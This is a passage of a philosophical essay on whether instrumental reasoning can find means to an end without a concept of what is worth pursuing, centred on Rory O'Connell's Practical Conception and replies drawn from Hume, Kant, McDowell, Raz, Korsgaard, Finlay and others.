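# Can a means-end reasoner find effective means without a concept of what is worth pursuing?

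## What the question asks

Means-end reasoning, which philosophers also call instrumental reasoning, is working out how to get something done. Most philosophers have assumed that it takes only knowledge of how the world works, especially of what causes what, so a reasoner with no idea of good or worthwhile ends could do it perfectly well. Rory O'Connell denied this in *The Efficacy of the Good* (2018). O'Connell argued that what counts as a means to an end depends on what is worthwhile about the end, so a reasoner who cannot see what is worthwhile about an end cannot find the means to it.

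A cook who sets out to make an omelette must know what an omelette is. The cook must also know what would produce one, such as that eggs set when they get hot, that a pan over a flame heats up, and that butter stops the eggs from sticking. Because several methods would work (butter or oil, two eggs or three, folded or flat), the cook has to choose one. Nobody in this debate thinks that a person needs a sense of what is worthwhile to know that eggs set when they get hot. The disagreement is about whether a person needs one to know what the end is, to recognise that something would be a way of achieving it, or to pick a way.

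### Ends, means and the practical syllogism

An end is what the reasoner is trying to do or achieve. In everyday speech, a means is often a tool, such as a pan for cooking eggs. Philosophers mostly use the word for actions, such as heating the pan, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) distinguishes several ways in which an action can help to bring about an end. Heating the pan is a causal means because it causes the eggs to cook. Playing the first movement of a sonata is a constitutive means because it is part of playing the sonata, not a cause of it. Registering for a conference fulfils a precondition of attending, and vaccination helps a pupil to complete the school year by preventing an illness that might have interrupted it. An action can also count as a means when it has only some chance of working.

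Constitutive means, which are parts of an end rather than causes of it, challenge the idea that means-end reasoning relies on causal knowledge. Knowing that the first movement belongs to the sonata is part of knowing what the sonata is, and information about causes can't supply that. But this does little to support the view that the reasoner needs a concept of the good, since the order of the movements is as much a matter of fact as what butter does in a pan. In this debate, "causal knowledge" is best read as short for factual knowledge of every kind.

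A means is necessary if the end cannot come about without it, and sufficient if taking it is enough. Heating the eggs is necessary for an omelette, but using butter is not, since oil would do. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, someone who has a job waiting in Alaska could fly there or take free passage on a merchant ship, so each means is sufficient and neither is necessary. A person who intends to go to Alaska and refuses to fly need not be irrational, because the ship is cheaper. But if a person intends to go and believes that they will get there only if they intend to fly, they are in a different position. If they still do not intend to fly, they violate the instrumental principle, which requires people to take the means to their ends or give the ends up. The principle applies only once the reasoner has some opinion about what the means are, and the dispute is about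 how the reasoner arrives at that opinion.

Since Aristotle, philosophers have set out this kind of reasoning as a practical syllogism. The major premise contains the end, the minor premise gives a possible means, and the conclusion is an action, rather than a belief as in an ordinary syllogism. O'Connell gives an example: break some eggs; hitting eggs on the side of the bowl will break them; so hit some eggs on the side of the bowl.

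Elizabeth Anscombe, whose book *Intention* (1957) did much to revive the topic, denied that the end is a premise. Small (2022), in *The Practicality of Practical Inference*, explains why with Anscombe's example of a farmer who reasons that the Hereford market has good Jersey cows, and so goes there. The farmer's wanting a Jersey cow determines how the fact about Hereford bears on what to do, but it is not itself one of the facts the farmer reasons from. Someone who wanted to ruin the farm might take the same fact as a reason to stay away.

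Wherever the end belongs, the important premise is the one about means. It seems that any observer could know that "Hitting eggs on the side of the bowl will break them", whether or not they had a use for broken eggs. If so, a merely factual reasoner can know it too. Alternatively, when the cook says "break them", the phrase may already express part of the cook's purpose. Small argues that premises of this sort are practical thoughts, but on Small's account they involve perception, skill and the first person. It would take a further argument to show that they involve a concept of the good.

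A final end is an end that someone pursues for its own sake. O'Connell's examples include being a good friend and living a glorious existence. Unlike making an omelette, these ends are never finished. A person can finish making a present for a friend, but the friendship goes on, and the present is one expression of it. An evaluative concept presents something as good, bad or worth pursuing. It may be general, like "good", or specific, like "cruel" or "friendly". The thought that butter is good for frying contains no evaluative concept in this sense, because it means only that butter works, and a reasoner could think it without any view on whether anything is worth frying. Philosophers test the issue by imagining a merely instrumental reasoner, which has only thoughts of that kind. It finds and takes means to its ends but has no concept of an end as worth pursuing.

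### Two conceptions and three claims

An instrumental thought is the thought that doing one thing is a means to doing or achieving another. O'Connell (2024), in *Two Conceptions of Instrumental Thought*, contrasts two views of what makes such thoughts true:

- On the Theoretical Conception, whether one action is a means to another does not depend on how the agent values the end.
- On the Practical Conception, the agent's reasons for pursuing the end help to fix what counts as a means to it.

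O'Connell regards the Theoretical Conception as the dominant assumption and defends the Practical one. Suppose one cook wants to use up eggs before a holiday and another wants to impress a critic. On the Theoretical Conception, adding a sixth egg is a way of making an omelette for both of them or for neither, and their purposes matter only to whether they should add it. On the Practical Conception, their purposes also matter to whether adding it is a means at all. The argument is that an end is too loosely specified to have means until its point is taken into account. If this is right, a reasoner who didn't understand the point could find the means only by luck.

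It would be easy to run together several quite different things under the heading "finding means depends on the good". In rising order of strength:

1. The standard claim: finding means requires some standard of success beyond a bare description of the end.
2. The conception claim: the reasoner must conceive of its final ends as good.
3. The goodness claim: the end must really be good, or there are no correct means to it.

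Each claim in the list follows from the one below it. O'Connell's version of the goodness claim is that to reason properly about means, one has to know that one's end is good. Nobody can know that an end is good without conceiving of it as good, so anyone who accepts this version must also accept the conception claim. This step depends on the word "know". If the goodness claim were only that bad ends have no correct means, it would not follow that the reasoner must have any view about which ends are good. The standard claim then follows from the conception claim, because if the reasoner has to conceive of its final ends as good in order to tell what would count as success, a bare description of those ends is not enough for the reasoner to tell.

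An argument for the standard claim does not by itself show that the reasoner needs a concept of what is worth pursuing. Suppose someone shows that "make an omelette" gives a cook too little to work from, since the cook also has to know how big, how well done and how soon. That supports the standard claim. But an order slip that reads "three eggs, soft in the middle, no browning, five minutes" would supply the missing details, and it contains nothing about whether the omelette is worth making. Perhaps only a cook with a conception of the good could make sense of the slip, but that would need a separate argument.

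The goodness claim goes a step further than the conception claim. A poisoner who sincerely believes that the victim's death would be a blessing meets the conception claim's requirement. But if the poisoner is wrong, the goodness claim, unlike the conception claim, implies that there was no correct way to dose the omelette. This conflicts with the ordinary thought that people can be good at finding the means to bad ends, an ability Aristotle called cleverness. O'Connell nevertheless denies that the conception claim is a stable position, and holds that the considerations in its favour already lead to the goodness claim.

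A proof that a bare description is enough would refute all three claims, while one clear case of correct reasoning towards a bad end would refute only the goodness claim.

### Having a concept, applying it, being moved by it

"A reasoner without evaluative concepts" can also be taken to mean someone who has the concept of the worthwhile but doesn't apply it to what they are doing. A hotel cook, for example, may have firm views about what makes a life go well and never apply them to making omelettes. That cook is not even close to being a merely instrumental reasoner.

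People can also apply the concept and not be moved. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason* describes a person who reads a mystery novel for another hour while judging that they should go back to work on a conference paper. This is weakness of will, in which the person fully judges what is worth doing but does not act on it. People also seem to be moved without applying the concept. Tenenbaum, in *The Guise of the Good*, cites Gary Watson's squash player, who in the middle of a humiliating defeat wants to smash the opponent in the face with the racquet. The player may feel this desire without finding the act good in any way.

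The conception claim is about applying the concept of a worthwhile end to one's own final ends, which requires having the concept but not being motivated to act on it. A person who thinks breakfast is worth making but stays in bed meets this requirement, and can still work out how to make it. So even a complete failure of motivation does not by itself show what someone could work out without the concept.

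The meaning of "applying" is less clear. Tenenbaum distinguishes two accounts of taking one's action to be good. On the "content" version, the agent believes that the action is good, and so must have the concept "good". If desires worked like that too, small children and animals would have no desires, or at least none of the kind that adults have. On the "attitude" version, taking something to be good is part of intending or wanting it, much as taking a proposition to be true is part of believing it, and no further belief about goodness is needed. A creature might then treat its ends as good without having the concept. That may not satisfy the conception claim, since O'Connell asks for "rational comprehension" of the end as good, which suggests the more demanding reading. A defender of the claim who accepted the attitude version would be defending a much weaker claim, which a dog digging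 for a bone might satisfy.

### The guise of the good

Tenenbaum distinguishes two versions of an old thesis called the guise of the good, which holds that we see whatever we do intentionally as good and, on many accounts, whatever we want as well. The thesis goes back at least to Plato, and Kant called it an "old formula of the schools". Hobbes reversed it, holding that people call good whatever they desire.

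Much of the question's appeal comes from the way we explain our actions. If someone says they are pumping water "so that it will go a mile further south", we still want to know why, until they give an answer like "so that it will reach children who have no clean water". Anscombe called this last kind of answer a desirability characterisation, a description that shows what is desirable about the thing wanted.

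The guise of the good is a thesis about wanting and acting, and it leaves open what someone needs in order to find means. One can hold that every end looks good to the person who has it, and also that this goodness plays no part in working out the means. O'Connell finds something like this combination in Anscombe, for whom an end must have a desirability characterisation but that characterisation is not part of the order of means. The link from the conception claim to the guise of the good is closer, because O'Connell counts the claim as a version of that thesis.

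So a counterexample to the guise of the good need not matter to the question about means. The squash player is a problem for the thesis about desire, and Tenenbaum reports the usual reply, that the prospect appears valuable to the player, who does not believe that it is. The example bears on the question about means only once the player starts to work out how to get within reach, while still seeing nothing good in the prospect.

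### Where the question was posed

O'Connell first posed the question in this form in the 2018 University of Chicago dissertation. In its last chapter, O'Connell argues for the goodness claim, that successful instrumental reasoning requires agents to recognise their ends as actually good. The abstract of *The Efficacy of the Good* states that "only a good end can contain a standard" for success. In the preface, O'Connell credits a paper on Aristotle by Agnes Callard, a philosopher at Chicago, with a version of the same thought, that a reasoner without a good end cannot deliberate well even about means.

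O'Connell's later chapter, *Against the Possibility of a Merely Instrumentally Rational Agent*, appeared in *Practical Reason in Historical and Systematic Perspective* (Conant and Ometto 2023). According to its abstract on PhilPeople, the chapter aims to show that we cannot coherently conceive of an agent whose practical rationality stops at instrumental reasoning. The abstract says that earlier arguments for this conclusion asked what it takes to have reasons to take the means to one's ends, or to be bound by the instrumental principle, while O'Connell starts from something more basic, the special kind of concept-use that instrumental reasoning involves.

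In the 2024 article, published in the *Philosophical Quarterly*, O'Connell argues that the Theoretical Conception prevents us from explaining how agents identify means to their ends, and sketches the alternative. O'Connell concludes in the abstract that nobody can successfully work out means to a final end without conceiving of that end as good in itself. This is the conception claim; the dissertation's goodness claim does not appear in the abstract.

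## The view that finding means takes only causal knowledge

The Theoretical Conception is much older than O'Connell's name for it, and people who agree about little else in ethics have held it. Modern followers of Hume usually think that practical reason only works out means, while followers of Kant and Aristotle think that reason also helps determine which ends to adopt. Yet O'Connell finds in all these camps the idea that one can understand means-end reasoning on its own, without any other kind of practical reasoning. Refuting Hume would therefore not refute many of the view's supporters.

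### Hume, Kant and McDowell

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume argued that reason discovers what is true or false, whereas passions, which for him include ordinary desires, are neither. So only a passion can set an end, and reason finds out what would bring it about, which is a question about causes. Finlay (2023), in *Against All Reason?*, describes this as theoretical reason "operating in the service of desire". On Hume's account, people can still make mistakes, for instance by choosing something too weak to produce the effect they want, but the mistake is then a false belief about the world.

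The Theoretical Conception follows from the Humean account of desire. On that account, wanting broken eggs is not a view about how anything is, so it cannot make it true or false that hitting eggs on a bowl breaks them. Humeans have since refined the account, and Michael Smith, for example, treats a desire as a disposition to do the thing desired. But they still hold that our ends come from desire and our knowledge of the means from belief.

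Kant rejected Hume's account of ends. He thought that reason requires some actions regardless of what anyone wants, and he called these requirements categorical imperatives. But his account of means was close to Hume's. A hypothetical imperative presents an action as necessary for something a person already wills, as in "if you want an omelette, break some eggs". Hypothetical imperatives rest on the principle that whoever wills an end also wills the necessary means. Kant thought this was true of anyone so far as they are rational, simply because of what it is to will an end.

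But the general principle contains no information about eggs. On O'Connell's reading of Kant, that information comes from theoretical knowledge of causal regularities. O'Connell cites a passage in which Kant says that judging whether an action is possible as an event in the world we perceive belongs to "the theoretical use of reason". *The Self-Sufficiency of Instrumental Reason*, a defence of Kant's theory, also treats how to achieve something as a theoretical question, on the ground that the answer states what is the case.

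In a discussion of Aristotle that O'Connell quotes, John McDowell tried to explain what makes deliberation correct. If the thinking that guides behaviour really is thinking, it must be possible to get it right. McDowell thought this was easy to explain when deliberation is only about means. The end is given from outside, so the deliberation does not have to establish that the end is worth pursuing. The deliberation is correct if it finds something that reliably brings the end about, which McDowell called "reliable efficacy". The knowledge it uses is "in itself theoretical".

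McDowell's version of this view is the hardest to refute. McDowell did not share Hume's view of ends, and held that recognising which ends are worthy takes a kind of understanding that theoretical knowledge cannot supply. McDowell can therefore accept that ends can be right or wrong, and that a good person sees things a bad one misses, because these points concern only which ends to have. O'Connell replies that an end taken as given in this way is not yet definite enough to have means. Still, McDowell's division seems very natural, since it takes good judgement to see that a friend needs cheering up, but only a recipe to bake them a cake.

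### From a given end to candidate actions

How would a reasoner with no values actually get from an end to a means? Finlay supplies definitions that suit the purpose. An end is a set of possible states of affairs, and a means is a possible course of action, or a necessary part of one, that may result in a member of that set. For O'Connell's cook, the end is the set of all the situations in which the eggs are out of their shells and in the bowl. The reasoner can then proceed like this:

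1. Take in a description of the end: the eggs are out of their shells and in the bowl.
2. Search for known generalisations with an outcome that fits the description: an egg cracks when it hits a hard edge, and an egg cracked over a bowl drops into it.
3. Check that the circumstances are right and the action is possible: there are eggs on the counter, and the cook has a free hand.
4. If something is missing but obtainable, make getting it a new end and start again: the bowl is in the cupboard, so open the cupboard.
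5. List every course of action that survives.

Finlay's "may result" is a little loose. Letting the cat walk along the counter may result in broken eggs, and if one lands in the bowl the cat has achieved the end. A stricter test would ask whether a course of action makes the end more likely than doing nothing would. Write E for the end, c for the circumstances, and P for probability. Then a course of action a is a means to E in c if the reasoner can do it and

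P(E | a, c) > P(E | doing nothing, c).

This inequality captures the Theoretical Conception because it has no term for how much the reasoner values E, or why. Two reasoners who use the same E and the same c will get the same means, even if they value eggs differently. Someone who holds the Practical Conception can accept the inequality but object that nobody can say which states belong in E until they know the agent's reasons for pursuing it.

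The procedure produces only a list of means. It does not pick the best one or check whether any of them are decent things to do. Finlay gives the example of someone who intends to give their wife a sapphire ring for their anniversary and finds that the only way to get one is to steal it. Finlay says the reasonable thing to do is to give up the end.

This seems to support the procedure. The person has to see that theft would get them the ring before they can recoil from it, so it seems an action can count as a means before anyone asks whether it is acceptable. An opponent could answer that stealing a ring was never a way of giving that present, because the point of an anniversary present rules it out. I suspect most people would find this answer strained for the ring but more tempting in other cases, such as cheering up a friend by lying to them. Either way, the answer is about what the end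 was and doesn't change the facts about how to obtain rings.

### The same map for opposite ends

Much of the view's appeal comes from the fact that the same practical information is useful to people with different aims. A getaway driver and an ambulance driver can use the same street map, and a farmer and a poisoner can learn from the same chemistry textbook. Someone who reads about locks out of curiosity can use what they learned when they get locked out of the house a year later.

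One of the better examples for the view comes from O'Connell, who rejects it. Two people use identical methods to break into the same car, one to steal a wallet from the front seat and the other to resuscitate the owner. It seems very likely that, at least for a while, they think the same thoughts about the window. Yet O'Connell denies that any part of their instrumental reasoning is the same.

The philosopher Aurel Kolnai made this point using the example of a physician, in a passage that Sylvan quotes in *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality*. To work out which treatments would cure a patient, physicians recall what they know, look things up, consider the peculiarities of the case and compare how well different methods have worked in similar ones. Kolnai observed that a consultant with no responsibility for the decision could do all of this just as well. The consultant needn't have the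 patient's recovery as an end. Kolnai concluded that finding the means is not practical deliberation, since what the physician knows differs only in amount and precision from what a layman might know about medicine without any practical purpose.

Advice works the same way. Finlay gives the example of telling someone that if they want to see a modern defence of rationalism, they should read Christine Korsgaard's *The Sources of Normativity*. Finlay thinks rationalism, the view that reason itself issues commands, is false, but the advice can still be sincere and correct. On Finlay's account, people who give such advice are informing others about a means, which they can do without wanting the end themselves.

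These examples show that reasoners with different ends share much of the knowledge they use to find means. They are weaker evidence that finding means takes nothing else. O'Connell agrees that a reasoner must have some idea of what reliably causes what, and denies only that this is enough. The two drivers use the same map, but the ambulance driver has to get close to a door that a stretcher can fit through, and the getaway driver would prefer a street with two exits. Kolnai's consultant has to know whether a treatment that saves the patient's life but leaves them blind should count as a cure.

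The defender's natural reply is to put such details into the description of the end, such as a door at least a metre wide or survival with sight intact. These are factual descriptions, and a valueless reasoner could work with them. The defender thereby concedes the standard claim, since "get there" and "cure the patient" are too bare to work from, but not that the reasoner needs to understand why anyone wants the door to be that wide. However, the procedure works only if the end already includes these details, and the defender must explain where they came from.

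### Seeing a means and having reason to take it

The best-known attacks on purely instrumental reason ask where the instrumental principle gets its authority and whether it could be the only requirement of practical rationality, not whether finding means takes only causal knowledge. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, some philosophers have held that instrumental rationality is the whole of practical rationality. If so, a person whose ends are not served by acting morally is not irrational to refuse. The critics questioned the instrumental principle because they wanted to resist this conclusion.

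One criticism is that ends do not generate reasons. Raz (2005), in *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*, starts from the thought that would-be murderers cannot give themselves a reason to poison someone just by making it their goal to kill them. On Raz's view, reasons to take means come from the value of what the means would help bring about. Under what Raz calls the facilitative principle, people who have an undefeated reason to do something have reason to follow any one of the plans open to them that would make it possible, whether or not doing it is one of their ends.

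Raz gives the example of Annabel, who cares only about her career but has a two-year-old child to look after. Feeding the child is not one of her ends, but she still has reason to do it, and so she has reason to buy food. If Raz is right, having an end is neither necessary nor sufficient for having a reason to take the means.

But Annabel knows how to feed a child and what food does. Raz adds that she will feed the child if its crying disturbs her, or to avoid prosecution, so she uses this knowledge when it suits her. Her failure is in what she cares about. The would-be murderer may know exactly how much poison to use while having no reason to use it.

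The facilitative principle relies on the kind of knowledge that the Theoretical Conception describes. In another of Raz's examples, someone has reason to visit their grandmother on Easter Island today, and so has reason to buy a plane ticket. If a strike stops the flights, the reason to buy the ticket disappears, because buying it would no longer help, but the reason to visit her remains. Only a fact about flights has changed, and a person could learn that fact without caring about the grandmother.

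A person can also have reason to take a means they have not recognised. Raz holds that facilitative reasons exist whether or not anyone recognises them, so a parent may have reason to buy a medicine they have never heard of. Recognising a means is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for having reason to take it.

Korsgaard (2008), in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, first published in 1997, challenges this view on different grounds. Korsgaard observes that most philosophers think it uncontroversial that reason requires us to take the means to our ends, but have not said what the requirement rests on. Korsgaard concludes that the instrumental principle "cannot stand alone". Unless there are also principles directing us to adopt certain ends, nothing requires us to take the means to any end.

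Part of Korsgaard's argument, which Finlay sets out mainly from *The Sources of Normativity*, is that willing an end differs from wanting it. People who will an end commit themselves to pursuing it even when they are later tempted to stop. Someone who gave in to difficulty, dread or dullness every time would never really will anything, because their will would be no different from whichever desire was strongest at the time. So willing an end involves holding oneself to something like a law.

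Korsgaard illustrates the failure with a woman who is determined to get over her fear of roller coasters but walks away in terror when the moment comes. The example depends on the woman knowing that she has to get on the ride and that it is right in front of her. If she had walked away because she mistook the ride for something else, her case would not illustrate the failure.

Even if Korsgaard is right that a creature with no principles for adopting ends is under no requirement to take any means, the creature might still see that getting on the ride is the way to get over the fear. On a more ambitious reading of Korsgaard, such a creature doesn't will ends at all, and so has no ends of its own to find means to. This would be a problem for the merely instrumental reasoner as philosophers usually imagine it, since it is supposed to take means to its ends as well as find them. But the creature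 could still work out how somebody else's end could come about, as Kolnai's consultant does.

Finlay takes the opposite view from Korsgaard and holds that there is no instrumental requirement of reason. For Finlay, a real command of reason must be possible to violate, and it must be evidently reasonable to expect people to comply with it. The simplest formulation, that people ought to do whatever is a means to something they desire, fails the second test because it would require them to take every available means at once, and to steal a ring if that would get them something they desire. After several repairs, Finlay reaches a version that passes this test, which says that if people intend an end and believe that some action is necessary for it, they ought either to intend the action or to stop intending the end.

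However, nobody can violate this version. Finlay argues that intending an end is simply intending to do what is necessary for it. A smoker who has resolved never to smoke again and then lights a cigarette has dropped the resolution, at least for the moment, or is deceiving themselves about it. Finlay thinks the woman at the roller coaster has likewise stopped intending to ride. On this view, "In order to achieve this, you must do that" means only that achieving this is impossible without doing that.

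Finlay's scepticism, if anything, supports the Theoretical Conception. If people cannot knowingly fail to intend the necessary means, they fail to do so only through ignorance, false belief or confusion, the kinds of problem that better information would correct.

Finlay also gives a causal account of identifying a means. Someone turns on the light to avoid stepping on the kitten in the dark, and in doing so startles the fish. Turning on the light and startling the fish are the same action, but it is a means to seeing the kitten only under the first description. On this account, to think of something as a means is to pick out the aspect of the action that brings about the end, which involves no thought about value.

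Sylvan's attack is the most radical because it targets instrumental reasoning itself. For Sylvan, reasoning is instrumental only if it starts from an end the person wants to promote, adds a belief that something would help, and concludes with an intention to use that thing as a means. Sylvan argues that very little of what people do fits this description. Someone who builds a toy house for fun does not lay each block as a means to building the house, since laying blocks is already part of building it. Going to the park is a precondition for flying a kite, not a means of doing so. Sylvan also thinks it is a kind of alienation to regard one's own actions purely as means, because the movements of one's hands would seem like puppetry.

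According to Sylvan, practical thinking holds together because people do things for the sake of what they value. They intend the parts of a worthwhile activity because the parts share in the value of the whole. If that is right, the instrumental principle is not what makes their actions rational.

Still, the builder has to know that these blocks, in this order, make a house. Sylvan's positive theory includes such knowledge as "non-normative beliefs" about what must be in place for an action to serve a value. These replace the beliefs about means in the standard account. Sylvan also endorses Kolnai's point about the physician, and allows that someone who skilfully carries out an activity that means nothing to them may show considerable theoretical rationality. Sylvan does not call that person practically rational, but they can still work out how to carry out the activity.

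One of Sylvan's examples is harder to explain on the Theoretical Conception. Someone who wants to respect a housemate's privacy works out what this involves at the moment, and decides to knock and wait. On this occasion, knocking is what respect consists in, rather than a way of producing it. A reasoner with only factual knowledge might have learned that people knock on bedroom doors, but it is less obvious that it would know what to do about a diary left open on the kitchen table. The difficulty here is in finding the means. Sylvan uses the example for another purpose, to distinguish this kind of reasoning from reasoning about how to promote an end.

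The debate about the requirement continues. Lee (2025), in *Brunero's Non-Normative Disjunctivism and Means-Ends Reasoning*, discusses a recent proposal about why people are irrational when their intentions don't fit their beliefs about means. As in the older debate, only someone who already has those beliefs can be irrational in this way.

### Starting from the concepts

A defender of the Theoretical Conception can therefore agree with Korsgaard that nothing requires a valueless reasoner to take the means to anything, with Raz that its ends give it no reason to, and with Sylvan that what it does is not practical rationality. Finlay and Korsgaard contradict each other, so the defender cannot accept everything both say, but the Theoretical Conception is compatible with either position. The defender can make these concessions because the reasoner would still see that hitting the eggs on the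 bowl will break them.

This is why O'Connell starts from the concepts used in instrumental thoughts. Arguments about reasons or requirements assume that the reasoner has instrumental thoughts and concern only their normative force. To show that a valueless reasoner could not find the means, one has to argue that it could not have those thoughts. If it could not, it would have no beliefs about means for the instrumental principle to apply to, and the question of whether the principle binds it would hardly arise.

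In the second step of the procedure, the reasoner matches the description of the end to the outcome of a generalisation. The cook is going to break some eggs, and hitting eggs on the side of the bowl will break them. The words match, but the Theoretical Conception also needs the concepts to match. O'Connell argues that they do not, because "breaking eggs" means something different for someone who is about to do it than for an observer who merely knows what makes eggs break.

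## How the point of an end fixes what counts as a means

In O'Connell's example, three people are each making a pair of jeans. One hopes to win the television contest *Project Runway*, another wants a present for a friend who likes plain clothes and thinks of himself as a bit of a cowboy, and the third is putting together an Elvis act. Classic blue denim would suit the friend but ruin the contestant's chances, and the Elvis act may need another material. O'Connell concludes that none of the three can tell what would count as success from the description "make a pair of jeans" alone.

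O'Connell makes the same point about breaking eggs and poisoning people:

| What the agent is doing | Why | What success also requires |
|---|---|---|
| Making jeans | To win a fashion contest | They look like high fashion |
| Making jeans | To please a friend with simple tastes | They are plain |
| Breaking eggs | To cook them with the yolks whole | The yolks survive |
| Breaking eggs | To surprise a partner in the next room with breakfast in bed | The partner hears nothing |
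| Poisoning people | To oppose a brutal regime | The dead do not look like martyrs |
| Poisoning people | To get out of their prison camp | The deaths attract no attention |

Which outcomes count as success depends on the purpose of an action as well as its description. If the task is to break some eggs, success requires whole yolks when the eggs are for frying, and quiet when the purpose is a surprise. A reasoner who knows the task but not its purpose cannot tell which outcomes count as success, and so cannot tell which actions would make success more likely.

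### The steps of the argument

O'Connell does not number the steps, but they are roughly these:

1. An action is a means to an end only if it contributes to achieving the end, so the end sets the standard that the means must meet.
2. A reasoner can therefore find means only to a determinate end, one specified well enough to settle what would count as achieving it.
3. A description such as "make a pair of jeans" does not settle this, because its success conditions vary with the agent's reason for acting.
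4. So the reasoner has to know the point of what they are doing.
5. If the point is a further end, that end needs a point too, and the series stops only at something the reasoner pursues for its own sake.
6. To know the point of an end pursued for its own sake is to see it as good.
7. So a reasoner who can find means must conceive of its final ends as good.

Hardly anyone would dispute the first two steps. The fourth amounts to the standard claim, and the seventh is the conception claim. A well-informed follower of Hume could accept O'Connell's argument through step 4 but no further.

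The abstract of O'Connell's 2024 article reaches the same conclusion, but it also makes a claim about the content of instrumental thoughts. The seven steps are only about what a reasoner has to know. For example, a cook who doesn't know that noise matters will not look for a quiet method. The abstract's claim is much bolder, because it implies that the thought "hitting the eggs on the bowl will break them" has a different content once the cook starts to care about noise.

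### Broken eggs and spoiled surprises

A critic could object to step 3 that the noisy cook has broken the eggs but failed to surprise anybody. Likewise, a poisoner whose victims become martyrs has killed them but made a political mistake. On this view, there are two means-end relations, each with its own standard. Hitting the eggs hard is a means to breaking them, but breaking them that way is not a means to the surprise. The Theoretical Conception can accommodate both claims.

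O'Connell answers that doing one thing as a means to another changes what kind of action it is. In Anscombe's best-known example, a man pumps poisoned water into the cistern of a house to kill the people inside, so his pumping is a poisoning. Similarly, the contestant is trying to win by making jeans, rather than doing two separate things. The contestant never wanted to make just any jeans, and O'Connell thinks the idea of making jeans is indefinite until an end makes it definite.

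This dispute is partly about how to describe the same facts. The cook has to know about the noise, and will end up using the same quiet method, whether noise spoils the breaking or only the surprise. But the Practical Conception concerns whether thoughts like "this will break the eggs" are true, and on that question ordinary judgement seems to favour the critic. If an egg is lying in pieces on the counter, few people would deny that it was successfully broken just because somebody heard it.

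O'Connell's argument would be stronger with ends like cleaning a room. A floor that is clean enough for a dance is not clean enough for surgery, and there seems to be no further fact about whether it is clean apart from any purpose. Small discusses a similar example from Anscombe, in which someone wants to make a particular hut inhabitable. That might mean furnishing it or making it warm, and more specifically heating it with a coke stove. A hut that is inhabitable for a weekend in July may not be inhabitable in January. With ends like these, whether even the first link has succeeded depends partly on the purpose, so step 3 looks right.

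### What a desirability characterisation adds

In another of Anscombe's examples, someone asks for a saucer of mud, and we want to know what it is for or what is nice about having it. Anscombe calls the answer a desirability characterisation, and thinks it plays no part in working out how to get the mud.

O'Connell thinks that without some idea of what is desirable about a thing, a person doesn't know what they are after and so can't work out how to get it. Someone who wants mud, for example, needs to know whether to get river mud or garden mud, and how wet it should be. If they want to show a child what clay soil looks like, these questions have answers. The same applies to making jeans as a present. Knowing that they are a present narrows down the jeans a little, but a present can be a thank-you, an apology or a joke, and jeans that are fine for one purpose may be awful for another. The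 agent need not have ready in words what makes the end desirable, since O'Connell allows for accidental barriers to being articulate.

A desirability characterisation also settles whether the end is itself a means to something else, by linking the particular end to a more general one. Until that is settled, O'Connell thinks, we can't settle what would serve the end, because the answer may depend on the further goal. Making jeans, for example, might be part of being a good friend or becoming the next Versace, final ends that O'Connell, following the philosopher Candace Vogler, calls "radically interminable".

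But a reasoner could settle what counts as success more simply. Suppose the person who wants mud has no further goal and doesn't care what kind it is. Then any mud in any saucer will do, and the end is about as definite as an end can be. Being indifferent to the details is different from leaving them unsettled. O'Connell would ask where the indifference comes from, because "any mud will do" is also an answer to what counts as success. The critic can propose a default rule that whatever fits the description counts unless something in the end excludes it. A reasoner could follow that rule with no concept of the good. It would often do things that nobody wanted, but they would be means to the end exactly as described.

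### The charge that the syllogism equivocates

McDowell holds that the minor premise of the cook's syllogism, "hitting eggs on the side of the bowl will break them", is purely theoretical knowledge. O'Connell sees two ways to defend this view and rejects both. The first is that the cook can grasp the end without grasping its point, which the determinacy argument is supposed to rule out. The second is that the cook knows the point but can understand the minor premise without it.

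Against the second defence, O'Connell argues that the syllogism would then equivocate, using the same words in two senses. According to O'Connell, "break some eggs" in the major premise includes whatever the cook's purpose requires, such as silence, but an observer's idea of breaking eggs does not. The minor premise might then be true, but it would be about something other than what the cook is trying to do.

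The comparison with the river shows why this goes too far. A river bank is not a kind of lender, but breaking an egg quietly is a way of breaking it. If the cook wants a quiet break and the premise covers only breaking, the reasoning has a gap that another fact can fill, perhaps that a light tap with a knife cracks an egg with hardly any noise. An observer could know that too. O'Connell says that the theoretical premise would be irrelevant to the agent's purposes, but a cook who didn't know what breaks eggs would struggle to find out what breaks them quietly.

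Anscombe's later work also contains a reply, which Small sets out. Suppose certain substances in the soil would feed the plants, and feeding the plants would make them grow spectacularly. A gardener who wants spectacular growth reasons back from the growth to putting the substances in the soil. Someone who notices that the substances are already there reasons forward and predicts the growth. Anscombe held that both use the same two conditionals and differ only in what they use them for. If O'Connell is right, the growth the gardener aims at and the growth the observer predicts fall under different concepts. Yet the gardener could find out whether the plan had worked by checking whether the observer's prediction had come true.

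Small disagrees with Anscombe here. A student may know that the centre of a circle is the midpoint of a diameter and still have no idea how to find the centre with a ruler and compasses. The student needs the thought that constructing a certain line will give the centre, and the ability to construct it. Small also borrows an example from the philosopher Anton Ford, in which someone knows that cutting the wire between the detonator and the explosive would disarm a bomb but can't tell which wire that is. These examples give O'Connell only half of what the charge needs. They show that the premises people act on differ from those an observer could state, but the student lacks a skill and the person with the bomb can't recognise a wire. Thinking about what makes the end worthwhile wouldn't help either of them.

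O'Connell considers a compromise inspired by Kant, in which the reasoner puts ordinary factual knowledge into a practical form. O'Connell objects that the knowledge is no longer the same once someone uses it practically, but grants that this needs more discussion. The objection makes learning look odd, because the person who read about locks out of curiosity would need a different piece of knowledge to get back into the house, and it would be hard to explain why the reading helped so much.

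### Could a longer description do the same work?

"Quietly" and "with the yolks whole" are factual details, like the width of the ambulance driver's door, and can go into the description of the end. The purposes in O'Connell's examples are factual too. Winning the contest means getting the judges' vote, and opposing the regime without making martyrs means opposing it without leading the public to rally round the dead. In E(d, p), then, p can be another description. A rival who thinks the contest is worthless could still see that blue denim will lose it. In these examples, "the point" of an action is only the next thing the agent is trying to bring about.

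O'Connell can reply that the descriptions would never be complete. Two famous examples from outside the debate about means and the good support this. In the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein imagines that someone tells him to show the children a game. He teaches them to gamble with dice, and the person says they didn't mean that sort of game. Wittgenstein asks whether the person must have had the exclusion of dice in mind when giving the order. Surely they need not have, but their complaint is still fair.

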